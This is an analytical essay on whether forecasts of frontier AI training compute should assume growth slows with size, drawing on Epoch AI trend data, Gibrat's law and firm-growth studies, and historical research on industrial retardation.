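# Should forecasts of frontier AI compute growth assume that growth slows with size?

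## What is growing, and what would it mean for growth to slow with size?

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. For the largest language models, that number has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organization Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026. On a logarithmic chart, where equal steps upward mean equal multiplications, this growth forms a steep, fairly straight line. To forecast how much computing the largest models will use in 2030, a forecaster has to decide whether to extend that line or assume that growth will slow.

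Forecasts usually start by extending the trend. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended a baseline of four to five times growth a year, before accounting for bottlenecks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), exponential growth in computing and other key inputs is technically feasible until around 2030, though that does not settle whether companies will keep paying for it.

Assuming that computing growth will slow can move a forecast by years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared a straight extension of OpenAI's computing growth with OpenAI's own projection, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI progress is proportional to growth in computing, and the slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. They call the scenario primarily illustrative,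 and their model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more chips. The slowdown in their scenario also comes from one company's plans, whereas a different argument for a slowdown relies on size alone. The argument is that large firms and large economies grow more slowly than small ones, so AI computing should slow too now that it has become large. Whether that argument works depends a good deal on which quantity is growing and on what "slow with size" means.

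### The quantities

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates it at 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, and at 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

The compute stock is all the AI chips that a company or the world has installed. Since chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into equivalents of one NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second at peak. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, perhaps 16 million of them were running by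 then. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's part of it grew about fourfold. A single developer's stock can grow faster than the world's for a while if the developer takes a larger share of the world's chips.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Analysts expect the large American cloud companies to spend about $800 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). That total includes some spending unrelated to AI and omits private and foreign companies. Capex differs from the cost of training a model. Epoch AI spreads the price of a chip cluster over its working life and counts only the share that falls within the model's training period, so a developer can double a model's training cost by training twice as long on chips it already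 has.

Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys.

We measure growth by the log growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of next year's size to this year's. A doubling is a log growth rate of 0.69, and a fivefold increase is 1.61. When a quantity is the product of two factors, their log growth rates add up to its own, so we can calculate what share of the growth came from each factor.

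### How much of the growth is spending?

| Quantity | Growth per year | Log growth rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 1.61 | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 1.25 | none given |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.40 | since 2023 |

All three growth rates come from Epoch AI's dashboard. If developers spend 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, training compute should grow by a factor of about 5.2 a year (3.5 × 1.49). In natural logarithms, spending accounts for 1.25 of the 1.65 total growth, or roughly three quarters.

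The price-performance data are too uncertain to support such a close match with the observed fivefold growth. The price-performance figure covers only the twelve quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 36 to 66% a year. Price-performance also improved unevenly, rising about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The figure is in constant 2025 dollars (it would be 45% in current dollars) and covers only chips, which make up about half of training cost.

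A cruder check, comparing just two models, avoids the mismatch of periods. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimates rise about 1,600-fold for training compute and 250-fold for cost, from $2 million to $500 million in 2023 dollars. The remaining factor of 6.5 is the growth in computing per dollar. On a log scale, spending again accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute. Two models are a small sample, and the earlier one's cost is heavily rounded. But an older Epoch AI trend for large models, with costs rising 2.4 times a year, would still put spending's share at about 70% when set against the same 1.49.

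Epoch AI breaks the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts: the number of chips per training run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Developers pay for more chips and for more time on them. They also pay more for faster chips, though price has risen much less than performance. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the P100 did in 2016, for roughly 200 times the performance.

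The split matters because statistics on firms and economies record sales, employees, assets and output, so they bear directly on spending growth (the 3.5) and only indirectly on price-performance growth (the 1.49). If a forecaster takes those statistics as a reason to halve the log growth rate of spending alone, training compute still grows 2.8 times a year. Halving the log growth rate of compute as a whole reduces that to 2.3 times, and after five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost three. Price-performance may slow as well, but the evidence for that would need to come from the history of chips rather than from company growth rates.

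### Three ways to continue the line

The simplest rule is growth at a constant rate: S(t) = S₀ × e^(gt), where S(t) is the size after t years, S₀ is the size today, and g is the log growth rate. Epoch AI tested this rule on past growth. Starting from GPT-3, fivefold annual growth gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The match is impressive, but hindsight helped in choosing the rate. Growth rates based on data from before GPT-3 range from 3.2 times a year (all notable models) to 6.9 times (the largest ones), which would have given forecasts from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

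Under a size rule, growth falls with the size already reached:

g = a − b ln S

Here S is size as a multiple of today's, a is today's growth rate and b is the strength of the slowdown. Suppose a = 1.61, which means growth of 5 times a year, and b = 0.05. When S reaches 10, g has fallen by 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12, and growth is 4.5 times a year. At S = 100 it is 4.0 times a year. Each tenfold increase in size subtracts the same amount from g, however far away any limit may be. Size-dependent deceleration is a fall in the growth rate caused by, or at least predictable from, the size already reached. If b = 0, the growth rate is constant.

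Under a limit rule, growth falls as size approaches a ceiling L:

g = k (1 − S/L)

This is the logistic curve, and slowing of this kind is called saturation. With k = 1.61 and a ceiling 1,000 times today's size, S still grows by a factor of 4.9 a year at S = 10, but by only 2.2 at S = 500. The slowing depends on the fraction of the ceiling already used, not on absolute size, so a small thing can saturate early and a huge one can keep growing at full speed. Training run length is a likely example within AI. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. They would stop lengthening then whether they used 10²⁶ or 10²⁹ FLOP.

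Strictly speaking, the size rule also has a ceiling, because it produces a Gompertz curve, which levels off at e^(a/b) times today's size. For b = 0.05, the ceiling is about 10¹⁴ times today's size, too remote to matter, but for b = 0.2 it is only 3,125 times. The Gompertz curve stops accelerating at about 37% of its ceiling and the logistic curve at half, as *From networked SIS model to the Gompertz function* (2021) sets out.

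The table applies all three rules to something that starts at size 1 and initially grows fivefold a year. The size rule uses b = 0.05 and is recalculated once a year. The limit rule uses a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Constant growth | Size rule | Limit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 | 125 | 99 | 111 |
| 4 | 625 | 392 | 385 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1,450 | 758 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 5,050 | 940 |

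The forecasts from the size rule and the limit rule stay within about 13% of each other for four years. Real measurements could not tell them apart during that time, because most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's chip sales data have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. Two years later, one forecast is more than five times the other.

More careful curve fitting does not solve this problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data on an S-shaped curve reveal a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. In its most extreme example, growth is exactly constant until the curve reaches half its ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from the first half would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. Forecasters who fit such curves anyway tend to place the turn close to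 the present. *Forecasting* (2020) describes a related bias in which a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. An S-curve fitted to AI compute may therefore show an imminent slowdown that comes mostly from the method. However, a straight line so far is poor evidence that the ceiling is distant.

The size rule is easier to test because it slows growth from the start. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At b = 0.05, growth that began at five times a year would have slowed to about 3.2 times a year by now. A slowdown that large should be visible in a long enough record, though one from a much smaller b might well go unnoticed.

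### Slowing with time

Growth can also slow over time for reasons that need not depend on how large the total is. For example, interest rates may rise, enthusiasm may fade, or engineers may use up the easy improvements. A simple time rule is g = a − ct, with t in years.

When size rises steadily over time, the time rule is hard to tell from the size rule. At fivefold growth, ln S rises by 1.61 a year, so a size rule with b = 0.05 and a time rule with c = 0.08 both predict that next year's g will be 1.53. Their predictions differ only when size does not track the date. If investment paused for a year and the total stayed flat, growth would resume at its old pace under the size rule but more slowly under the time rule. A company that started late would also help distinguish the rules, because it would be small when its rivals were large.

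AI chip sales illustrate this ambiguity. The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the arrival of the H100. Growth could have slowed because the base was larger or because a one-time rush ended, and one series is not enough to tell which.

### Average growth and the spread of growth

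The idea that large things grow more slowly and more steadily combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The mean effect is the claim that larger units grow more slowly on average. The variance effect is the finding that growth rates vary less among larger units. Gibrat's law, the hypothesis that a firm's proportional growth does not depend on its size, rules out the mean effect. Its strict form also rules out the variance effect.

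A narrower spread of growth rates among large firms is easy to mistake for slower average growth. Suppose there are many small firms and many large firms, and growth rates in both groups are normally distributed around an average of 10% a year. The standard deviation is 40 percentage points among the small firms and 10 among the large ones. About one small firm in six will grow by more than 50% in a given year, compared with about one large firm in 30,000. Someone who saw only a list of the fastest growers could easily conclude that growth slows with size, even though average growth is the same in both groups.

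A mean effect lowers a forecast's central estimate by an amount that depends on b. A variance effect leaves that estimate unchanged but narrows the range around it, so growth far above the average for a given size is rarer. AI spending is already growing that fast, so a forecaster who finds only a variance effect among firms still has to decide how much the rarity of such growth should count against its continuing.

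## Do large firms grow more slowly than small ones?

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed a simple model of how an economy comes to have many small firms and a few enormous ones. Every year, luck multiplies each firm's size by some factor, and the odds are the same for a workshop as for a conglomerate:

S(t + 1) = S(t) × (1 + ε)

Here ε is a random growth rate. *Scaling behavior in economics* (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1996) lists two assumptions that the model adds to Gibrat's law: a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in the next, and firms do not affect one another.

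In this model, growth multiplies a firm's size by random factors, which adds random amounts to the logarithm of its size. After many years, the logarithms form a bell curve and the sizes have a long upper tail, roughly as real firm sizes do. The bell curve should also keep widening, with a variance that rises in proportion to time, but Amaral and colleagues found no widening among listed American manufacturers between 1974 and 1993. The arrival of new firms and the loss of old ones, which Gibrat left out, may keep the distribution from widening. Even a weak mean effect could do the same, because if the largest firms grow slightly more slowly than other firms, they eventually stop pulling away from them. Researchers have to look at the growth rates themselves to find out whether a mean effect exists.

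### Listed American manufacturers

Amaral and colleagues studied every publicly traded manufacturer in Compustat, a database that draws on the reports listed companies must file with the US securities regulator. They calculated each firm's annual log growth rate of sales in constant dollars and grouped the firms into size classes, each with an upper limit eight times that of the class below.

Average growth was about the same in every size class. Straight-line fits of average growth against the logarithm of sales had slopes smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, and the sign changed from year to year. The b in the size rule, g = a − b ln S, is this slope with its sign reversed. At b = 0.01, a thousandfold increase in size lowers the log growth rate by 0.07, so something that grows fivefold a year would slow to 4.7 times. The value used in the earlier worked example, b = 0.05, would slow it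 to 3.5 times. The yearly data are noisy, and the sample may lean toward successful companies. But that bias would more likely create an apparent effect of size on average growth than hide a real one, since a small firm usually has to do well before it can list its shares.

On a logarithmic scale, the distribution of growth rates within each class formed a tent, with a sharp peak at the average and nearly straight sides, where a normal distribution would form a dome. Extreme growth is much more common under a tent-shaped distribution. In the earlier example, a normal distribution implied that about one large firm in 30,000 would grow by more than 50% in a year. A tent-shaped distribution with the same average and standard deviation makes it about one in 570, and the real tails were somewhat fatter still. A forecaster who assumes a normal distribution will therefore greatly underestimate how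 often large firms grow very fast.

The strong relationship in the data was between size and spread. The standard deviation of growth rates fell as a power of sales:

σ ∝ S^(−0.20)

The margin of error on the exponent is 0.03. A firm with ten times the sales has 63% of the spread in its growth rates, and a firm with a hundred times the sales has 40%. The exponent was between 0.18 and 0.20 whether the team measured size by sales, assets, employees, cost of goods sold, or plant and equipment, and it held over eight orders of magnitude in sales. The result also doesn't depend on using listed companies. Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues (2018), in *Growth volatility and size*, used official business registers from several countries and found an average exponent of −0.18. National economies have a similar exponent.

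So these manufacturers had a clear variance effect and no detectable mean effect.

### Studies in which small firms grow faster

Other researchers did find that average growth falls with size, mostly in samples with more small firms. In *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth* (1987), Evans studied about 20,000 American manufacturers between 1976 and 1982 and found that employment growth fell with both size and age. A companion paper, *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (1987), used 42,339 firms in 100 industries and found that growth fell with size in 89% of the industries and with age in 76%. Each regression included both size and age, so age alone does not explain the size effect. Evans also corrected for the firms that closed during the period.

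Bronwyn Hall, also writing in 1987, measured firms by their number of employees and found that growth fell slightly with size. Singh and Whittington (1975) had measured firms by their assets and found that growth rose slightly with size. *The Growth and Failure of U.S. Manufacturing Plants* (Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson, 1989) followed more than 200,000 plants that opened between 1967 and 1977. Expected growth fell with size for plants whose owner had only one plant, but rose with size for plants whose owner had several.

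Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, in *Gibrat's Law*, surveyed about 60 such papers and concluded that the law is neither generally valid nor systematically wrong. It holds best among the largest firms and in some service industries. In 1958, Simon and Bonini confirmed it for the 500 largest American industrial corporations. Bianco and Sestito rejected it for Italian firms as a whole in 1993 but accepted it for those with more than 45 employees. Evans found that departures from the law shrink as firms get larger. But Contini and Revelli, who studied Italian manufacturers, found that growth declined modestly with size, and by about as much among large firms as in the full sample.

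For AI, this pattern matters more than the overall tally. The average effect of size on growth fades out somewhere below a hundred employees. The companies that buy most AI chips are among the largest in the world, so the effect gives no reason to expect them to slow.

### How a size effect can appear where there is none

Suppose that 10% of small firms close each year and the survivors grow by 15% on average, while only 1% of large firms close and the survivors grow by 4.5%. If a researcher counts each closure as a loss of 100%, both groups grow by about 3.5% and Gibrat's law holds. If the researcher looks only at survivors, small firms seem to grow more than three times as fast, because a bad year can make a small firm close and drop out of the data, whereas a large firm usually shrinks and stays in.

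Dunne and colleagues found both parts of this pattern in their data. Larger plants failed less often, and among survivors, larger plants grew more slowly. Fariñas and Moreno (2000) studied 1,971 Spanish manufacturers and found that the two tendencies cancelled out, leaving no significant link between size and expected growth. Acs and Audretsch used the same database as Evans but included closures, and found no significant difference in average growth between size classes in 60% of 408 industries. Comparing four size classes is a less sensitive test than a regression, so part of the contrast with Evans may come from the method.

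Including companies that closed does not always make the data fit Gibrat's law, which holds that growth is independent of size. In 1962 Edwin Mansfield tested the law on steel, oil refining and tire companies over several periods. He rejected it in seven cases out of ten with closures included, but in only four out of ten without them. Evans, and Dunne and Hughes in a British sample of more than 2,000 companies, still found that smaller firms grew faster on average after correcting statistically for closure. Survivorship probably explains some, but not all, of the faster average growth of small firms in this literature. It should matter little for the listed manufacturers, since companies of all sizes left that sample at nearly the same rate.

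The right version of the law depends on the question. An investor in one company cares about the chance that it closes, and so needs a version that includes firms that fail. The version for surviving firms suits frontier training compute, which is measured by the largest model among developers that haven't run out of money.

Regression to the mean can produce a size effect even when no firm closes. Suppose a group of firms all hover around 100 employees, with even odds of having 80 or 125 in any given year. None is growing in the long run. Of the firms with 80 employees this year, half will have 125 next year, so the group averages a log growth rate of 0.22, or about 25%. The firms with 125 employees average −0.22. Anyone who sorts these firms by starting size will find that noise alone makes the small ones grow and the large ones shrink.

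A common remedy is to sort firms by their average size over the two years. In the example, every firm that moved then falls in the same middle group, at 102.5 employees, where the rises and falls cancel. But when changes last, this method can make growth seem to rise with size. If two firms start with 100 employees and one grows permanently to 150 while the other shrinks permanently to 67, their averages are about 125 and 83, so the firm that grew is counted as the larger one. Sorting by starting size exaggerates any slowdown in average growth with size to the extent that changes are temporary, while sorting by average size hides it to the extent that they are permanent. The true effect should usually lie between the two results.

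Averaging percentage changes also makes small firms seem to grow faster than large ones, even if the only difference is that their growth varies more. A firm that doubles and then halves ends at its original size, but its changes of +100% and −50% average +25%. Larger swings raise this average further, and small firms have larger swings. Averaging logarithmic changes avoids this problem.

### Age instead of size

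*Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2013) argued that earlier researchers had mostly mistaken the effect of being young for the effect of being small. It analyzed more than 70 million firm-years between 1992 and 2005, using Census Bureau records of every private nonfarm American business with at least one employee. It measured growth as the change in employment from one year to the next divided by the average of the two years' employment, which gives +200% for a new firm and −200% for one that closes. It also removed the effect of takeovers, so that buying another company did not count as growth.

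When Haltiwanger and colleagues sorted firms by starting size and did not control for age, they found that firms with one to four employees grew on average 15.2 percentage points a year faster than firms with 500 or more. The gap was only 3.3 points for firms with five to nine employees and 1.7 points for those with ten to 19, so nearly all of the effect came from the smallest firms. The main reason is that start-ups, almost all of which are small, each enter the data with a growth rate of +200%.

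The researchers then compared firms of different sizes while holding the mix of ages constant, and growth no longer fell systematically with size. When they sorted firms by starting size, the smallest still grew fastest, but firms with five to 499 employees grew more slowly than the largest class. When they used average size instead, growth rose with size up to 500 employees.

Age explains much less of the growth of existing firms that stay in business. Among those firms, Haltiwanger and colleagues found that growth fell strongly with starting size and rose with average size, and controlling for age made little difference to either result. This partly reconciles their findings with those of Evans, who also found that growth fell with starting size after controlling for age and correcting for closures. The remaining dispute is over how much of a firm's change in a given year is temporary.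 Haltiwanger and colleagues prefer average size because growth in one year tends to reverse in the next, especially among small firms. Sorting by starting size and sorting by average size should disagree less where reversals are weaker, as among larger firms, and Haltiwanger and colleagues report that Gibrat's law holds approximately once the smallest firms are excluded.

Their largest size class starts at 500 employees, so their data cannot separate large firms, such as a regional manufacturer, from giants like Walmart. They also note that hardly any young firm has more than 10,000 employees, so a new AI developer with billions of dollars in spending has few counterparts among the 70 million observations.

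If firms slow with age rather than size, a forecaster should still expect a slowdown, because a growing company also gets older. The slowdown would follow the time rule instead of the size rule, so a company that is large for its age would have more growth ahead of it than its size suggests. It is unclear whose age should count for AI compute as a whole. Some developers are a few years old, while Google and Microsoft, which pay for much of the hardware, are decades old.

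### Sales growth among the most valuable companies

Investors often get their idea of how size affects growth from tables of past sales growth. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016), a reference work from the bank Credit Suisse, tabulates inflation-adjusted sales growth from 1950 to 2015 for the world's 1,000 largest companies by stock-market value, sorted by their sales in the starting year.

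| Sales in starting year | Median growth per year over five years | Share growing above 45% over one year | Share growing above 45% a year over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 11.2% | 15.1% | 11.3% |
| $325–700 million | 7.3% | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| $4.5–7 billion | 4.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Above $25 billion | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Above $50 billion | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The figures come from Mauboussin and colleagues, who conclude that investors should lower their expectations as companies get larger. The decline is large, and median growth falls from each of their ten size classes to the next, even among very large companies, where most academic studies find little or no decline.

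Size looks more important in the table than in the regressions, partly because the table doesn't adjust for age and includes only companies that survived the whole period. It also sorts companies by starting sales, which introduces regression to the mean. The table reports medians, which reduces the distortion from averaging percentages. That distortion would otherwise be severe, since median one-year growth in the smallest class is 12.1% and the mean is 61.0%.

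The way companies enter the sample probably matters most. To rank among the world's 1,000 most valuable companies with only $200 million in sales, a company must have a very high share price relative to its sales, and investors pay such prices when they expect rapid growth. A company with $50 billion in sales can make the list with mediocre prospects. The lowest sales class therefore contains small companies that investors expect to grow quickly, and this selection weakens with each higher class, which would produce a steady decline in growth even if size itself had no effect. Companies were also smaller in 1950, so the low-sales classes probably draw more heavily on the postwar boom and the high-sales classes on the slower decades after it.

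The table accurately describes famous companies but likely overstates how much size slows growth, so it is useful as an upper bound. As a rough guess, a typical company has sales of $160 million in the lowest class and $50 billion in the class above $25 billion. With those figures, the gap between the medians of 11.2% and 2.0% corresponds to b = 0.015, which is less than a third of the 0.05 in the worked example.

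Yet the same gap is very large in proportional terms, since it removes about four fifths of the growth. A forecaster applying it to AI has to choose between subtracting the same amount from the log growth rate and cutting that rate by the same proportion. Over a 300-fold increase in size, subtraction would slow fivefold annual growth to 4.6 times a year, while the proportional cut would slow it to about 1.35 times. The near-zero slope among listed manufacturers raises the same question, because a slope of 0.01 is small relative to a log growth rate of 1.61 but not relative to the few percent at which most firms grow. Firm statistics are little help in choosing, because hardly any of the firms in them grow fivefold in a year. The size rule is usually written as a subtraction, and a forecaster who instead scales growth down proportionally is adding an assumption that the regressions did not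 test.

### Why the growth of large firms varies less

The obvious explanation for the variance effect is diversification. Suppose a firm consists of K units of equal size, such as product lines or divisions, and each has a growth rate with standard deviation σ₀. If the units rise and fall independently, good and bad years partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the firm is

σ = σ₀ / √K

A larger firm has proportionally more units, so the spread falls with size to the power of −0.5. A firm ten times as large would have 32% of the spread, and one a hundred times as large would have 10%. At the other extreme, if all the units always moved together, their fluctuations would not cancel, so the exponent would be zero and large firms would be as volatile as small ones.

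The measured exponent of about 0.2 lies between these cases, so large firms are steadier than small ones but much less steady than a group of independent businesses with the same total size. Singh and Whittington concluded in 1975 that the parts of a firm must be related. Those parts share managers, suppliers, customers and a brand, and a recession affects most of them at once.

Correlation alone does not produce the right curve, however. If every pair of units has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes

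σ = σ₀ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.1, a firm with ten units has 44% of the volatility of a single unit, a firm with 100 units has 33%, and a firm with 1,000 units has 32%. Volatility falls quickly at first and then levels off, instead of shrinking by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in size.

Another possibility is that the units are very unequal. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, examine two models of this kind. In one, which Xavier Gabaix developed in 2011 to explain swings in national economies, a few units are far larger than the rest. In the other, from Wyart and Bouchaud in 2003, the number of units also varies widely between firms of similar size. With independent units, a firm's volatility is

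σ = σ₀ × √H

where H is the sum of the squared shares of the units in the firm's sales. For 100 equal units, H is 0.01 and the firm has a tenth of a single unit's volatility. If one unit brings in half of the sales and the other 99 divide the rest equally, H is about 0.25 and the firm has half of a single unit's volatility. On paper both firms have 100 lines of business, but one is five times as volatile as the other. When lopsided firms are common, volatility declines slowly with size, as it does in the data.

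These models can match both the slow decline in volatility with size and the non-normal distribution of growth rates. Related models that treat firms as bundles of units do worse. Moran and Massimo Riccaboni found in 2024 that they reproduce the shape of the distribution but not the link between size and volatility. The two better models also failed when Moran and colleagues tested them in more detail on listed American companies. Very volatile firms were rarer than the models predict. The models also imply that several statistical measures of volatility should all decline with size at the same rate, but in the data they did not. Finally, the models predict that each firm's growth, divided by that firm's own volatility, should follow a normal distribution, especially for large firms with many units, but extreme growth was too common at every size.

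The persistence of extreme growth is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on diversification. If a large firm's growth were the sum of many separate successes and failures, extreme years should be very rare. They are more common than that, which suggests that some shocks affect most of a large firm at once, or that a single line of business can dominate the company's growth. Moran and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms behind firm growth are not yet well understood.

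Without an accepted mechanism, the exponent of 0.2 only summarizes past data, and it appears not to hold at the sizes that matter for AI. Moran and colleagues found that volatility falls more slowly among the very largest companies than the power law implies. Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025), in *Rethinking Volatility Scaling in Firm Growth*, found the same pattern among French manufacturers, with volatility falling steeply with size among small firms and flattening among larger ones. They attribute the flattening to the largest firms not always being the most productive, and volatility declines more steeply in industries where size and productivity are more closely correlated.

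The Credit Suisse figures show the same pattern. The standard deviation of five-year sales growth is 21.8 percentage points in the smallest class and 8.5 points for companies with sales of $3 billion to $4.5 billion. Above that it stops falling, and for companies with sales over $25 billion it is 8.6 points. If the power law had continued, it would have fallen to about 5 points. A forecaster who used the exponent to set a range for a company that large would make it roughly 40% too narrow.

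## Do industries and national economies slow as they grow?

A firm's growth can slow because it loses customers to a rival, even while its industry grows as fast as before. Such losses don't change the industry's total, so whole industries may be a better guide to AI computing. Economists in the 1920s and 1930s found that most industries they could measure grew more slowly as they aged, a pattern they called retardation.

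### Retardation in American industry

Kuznets (1930), in *Secular movement in production and prices*, studied how one industry after another leads an economy, grows fast for a while, then slows and is overtaken. Burns (1934), in *Retardation in the Growth of Industries*, tested this pattern on 142 American series, such as tons of pig iron, bushels of wheat and railway passenger-miles. Most of the series ran from about 1870 to 1929.

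Burns calculated each industry's growth rate over overlapping decades and then measured how quickly that rate fell (the rate of retardation). Pig iron's rate of retardation was 1.2% a decade, which means its growth fell from 8.5% a year in 1875 to 7.2% in 1885 and 5.9% in 1895. At growth rates like these, the rate of retardation is roughly the number of percentage points of annual growth an industry loses each decade.

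Of the 142 series, 122 slowed by more than 0.2% a decade, the rate at which American population growth was slowing. The median slowdown was about 1% a decade, and every mineral in the sample slowed. But no industry's growth rate fell in every successive period.

Industries that had grown fastest also tended to slow fastest. Aluminum's growth slowed by 11.5% a decade, and across 99 series the correlation between fast growth and fast slowing was 0.63. The size rule, g = a − b ln S, predicts such a correlation because it makes the growth rate fall each year by b times g, so an industry growing at 10% a year loses growth about twice as fast as one growing at 5%. But the correlation doesn't prove that size is the cause, because output follows exactly the same curve if growth decays by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the industry's size.

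Some of the slowing is also simple arithmetic, because an industry that starts from almost zero grows by a larger percentage in its first years than it ever can later. Burns called this part of the finding "little short of an arithmetic truism". But only a few of the series began near an industry's birth, so most of the slowing needs another explanation.

Between 1875 and 1895, the fitted trend for pig iron quadrupled while its log growth rate fell from 0.082 to 0.057. This gives a b of about 0.017, close to the 0.015 from the Credit Suisse table of company sales. If the log growth rate of AI compute fell by the same amount with each quadrupling in size, fivefold annual growth would slow to 4.4 times a year after a thousandfold increase. But pig iron's fall was also a 30% loss, and the same proportional loss would slow fivefold growth to 3.1 times a year after only a fourfold increase. As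 with firms, the effect on an AI forecast depends mostly on whether the growth rate is assumed to fall by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion.

### Why industries slowed

Kuznets and Burns gave similar explanations for why industries' growth slows, and size plays a small part in both. Kuznets considered slowing technical progress the main cause. An industry usually grows out of one major invention, and each improvement leaves less to improve. Between 1769 and 1778, for example, Smeaton and Watt cut the coal that a steam engine burned from 30 pounds per horsepower-hour to nine, so later engineers could save at most nine more. Kuznets examined the histories of six industries and found that technical progress had slowed in all but copper.

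Burns also emphasized competition from newer industries, which drew away customers, capital, workers and materials. Cars and tractors replaced horses, freeing about 25 million acres of cropland and slowing growth in oat and hay production. Efficiency gains in one industry also slowed the growth of its suppliers. American power plants burned 6.4 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1902 but 1.68 pounds in 1929, which held back coal mining even as electricity generation grew rapidly.

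Limited demand also slowed growth, because adventurous buyers adopt a new product first and the rest are harder to persuade. Population growth, a popular explanation at the time, accounted for little outside staple foods.

The depletion of natural resources was the closest thing to a true size effect. Miners usually dig the best deposits first, so past output makes further growth harder. Copper ore often contained 20 to 50% copper before 1870 but averaged 2.5% in 1906. But better technology outweighed depletion in most extractive industries, with anthracite coal and whaling among the exceptions.

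Saturation does not fit the histories well either. If an industry were approaching a fixed ceiling, as in a logistic curve, its output should level off and stay there. Burns almost never found such a plateau. Industries that stopped growing usually soon began to shrink, as they would if something newer were displacing them.

Some industries also sped up again without first becoming smaller, which is hard to explain if size had slowed them. Growth in American rubber imports was slowing until about 1910, when demand for car tires revived it. Sulphur production grew rapidly after Herman Frasch found a way to melt the mineral underground and pump it to the surface. Output rose from 5,000 tons in 1902 to 85,000 tons in 1904, or about fourfold a year, and then to 364,000 tons in 1908. Over the next 21 years it grew by about 9% a year.

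After most such restarts, growth began to slow again. Burns's rule therefore describes what happens between breakthroughs, and the time since the last breakthrough predicts an industry's growth better than its total output does. The rule is hard to apply to AI computing without deciding what counts as a breakthrough and whether another is coming.

### A total can speed up while its parts slow down

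An economy does not necessarily slow when its individual industries do. Suppose an economy consists of an old industry with an output of 90 and a new one with an output of 10. In the first decade, the old industry grows by 2% a year and the new one by 15%. In the second decade, their growth slows to 1.5% and 10%. The economy's growth still rises from 4.1% a year to 4.5%, because the faster-growing industry now makes up a larger share of it.

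In *The Growth of Total Production*, a later chapter of the same book, Burns (1934) looked for slowing in the American economy as a whole. One index of total production rose ninefold between 1870 and 1930, or 3.7% a year, while its growth slowed by 0.5% a decade. The index probably overstated the slowing, because such indexes gave too little weight to new industries. Growth slowed by 0.1% a decade in an index with a fixed list of 49 series, but sped up by 0.2% a decade in one that added new series over time, reaching 87. Burns concluded that any slowdown had probably been slight and that growth might even have sped up.

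Forecasters should therefore expect less slowing when they define what they are forecasting more broadly. Sales of any one generation of AI chips will presumably slow and then fall as buyers move to the next. Total computing power includes every generation, so in this respect it is more like the economy than like pig iron.

There is one sense in which a growing part must slow. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, derives it from the arithmetic of market shares. If a product has a share s of its market and grows faster than its combined rivals by an amount d, its share grows at the rate

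(1 − s) × d

If a product grows 20 percentage points a year faster than its competitors, its market share grows by 19.8% a year when it has 1% of the market and by 10% a year when it has half. The slowdown depends on the product's size relative to the market and is negligible until its share becomes substantial.

According to Metcalfe, Glenday (1938) found retardation in eight British industries, and Fabricant (1942) found it in American manufacturing between 1899 and 1939. Stigler (1947), Hoffmann (1949) and Gaston (1961) examined more industrial data but did not develop the theory. By then most growth economists had turned to models of the whole economy, which do not show the rise and fall of individual industries.

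More recent data come from *Adaptive Economic Growth* (Metcalfe, Foster and Ramlogan, 2003), which followed 459 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1996. The correlation between each industry's share of output in 1958 and its share in later years fell almost continuously, so the industries must have grown at different rates. This does not establish that the typical industry slowed with age.

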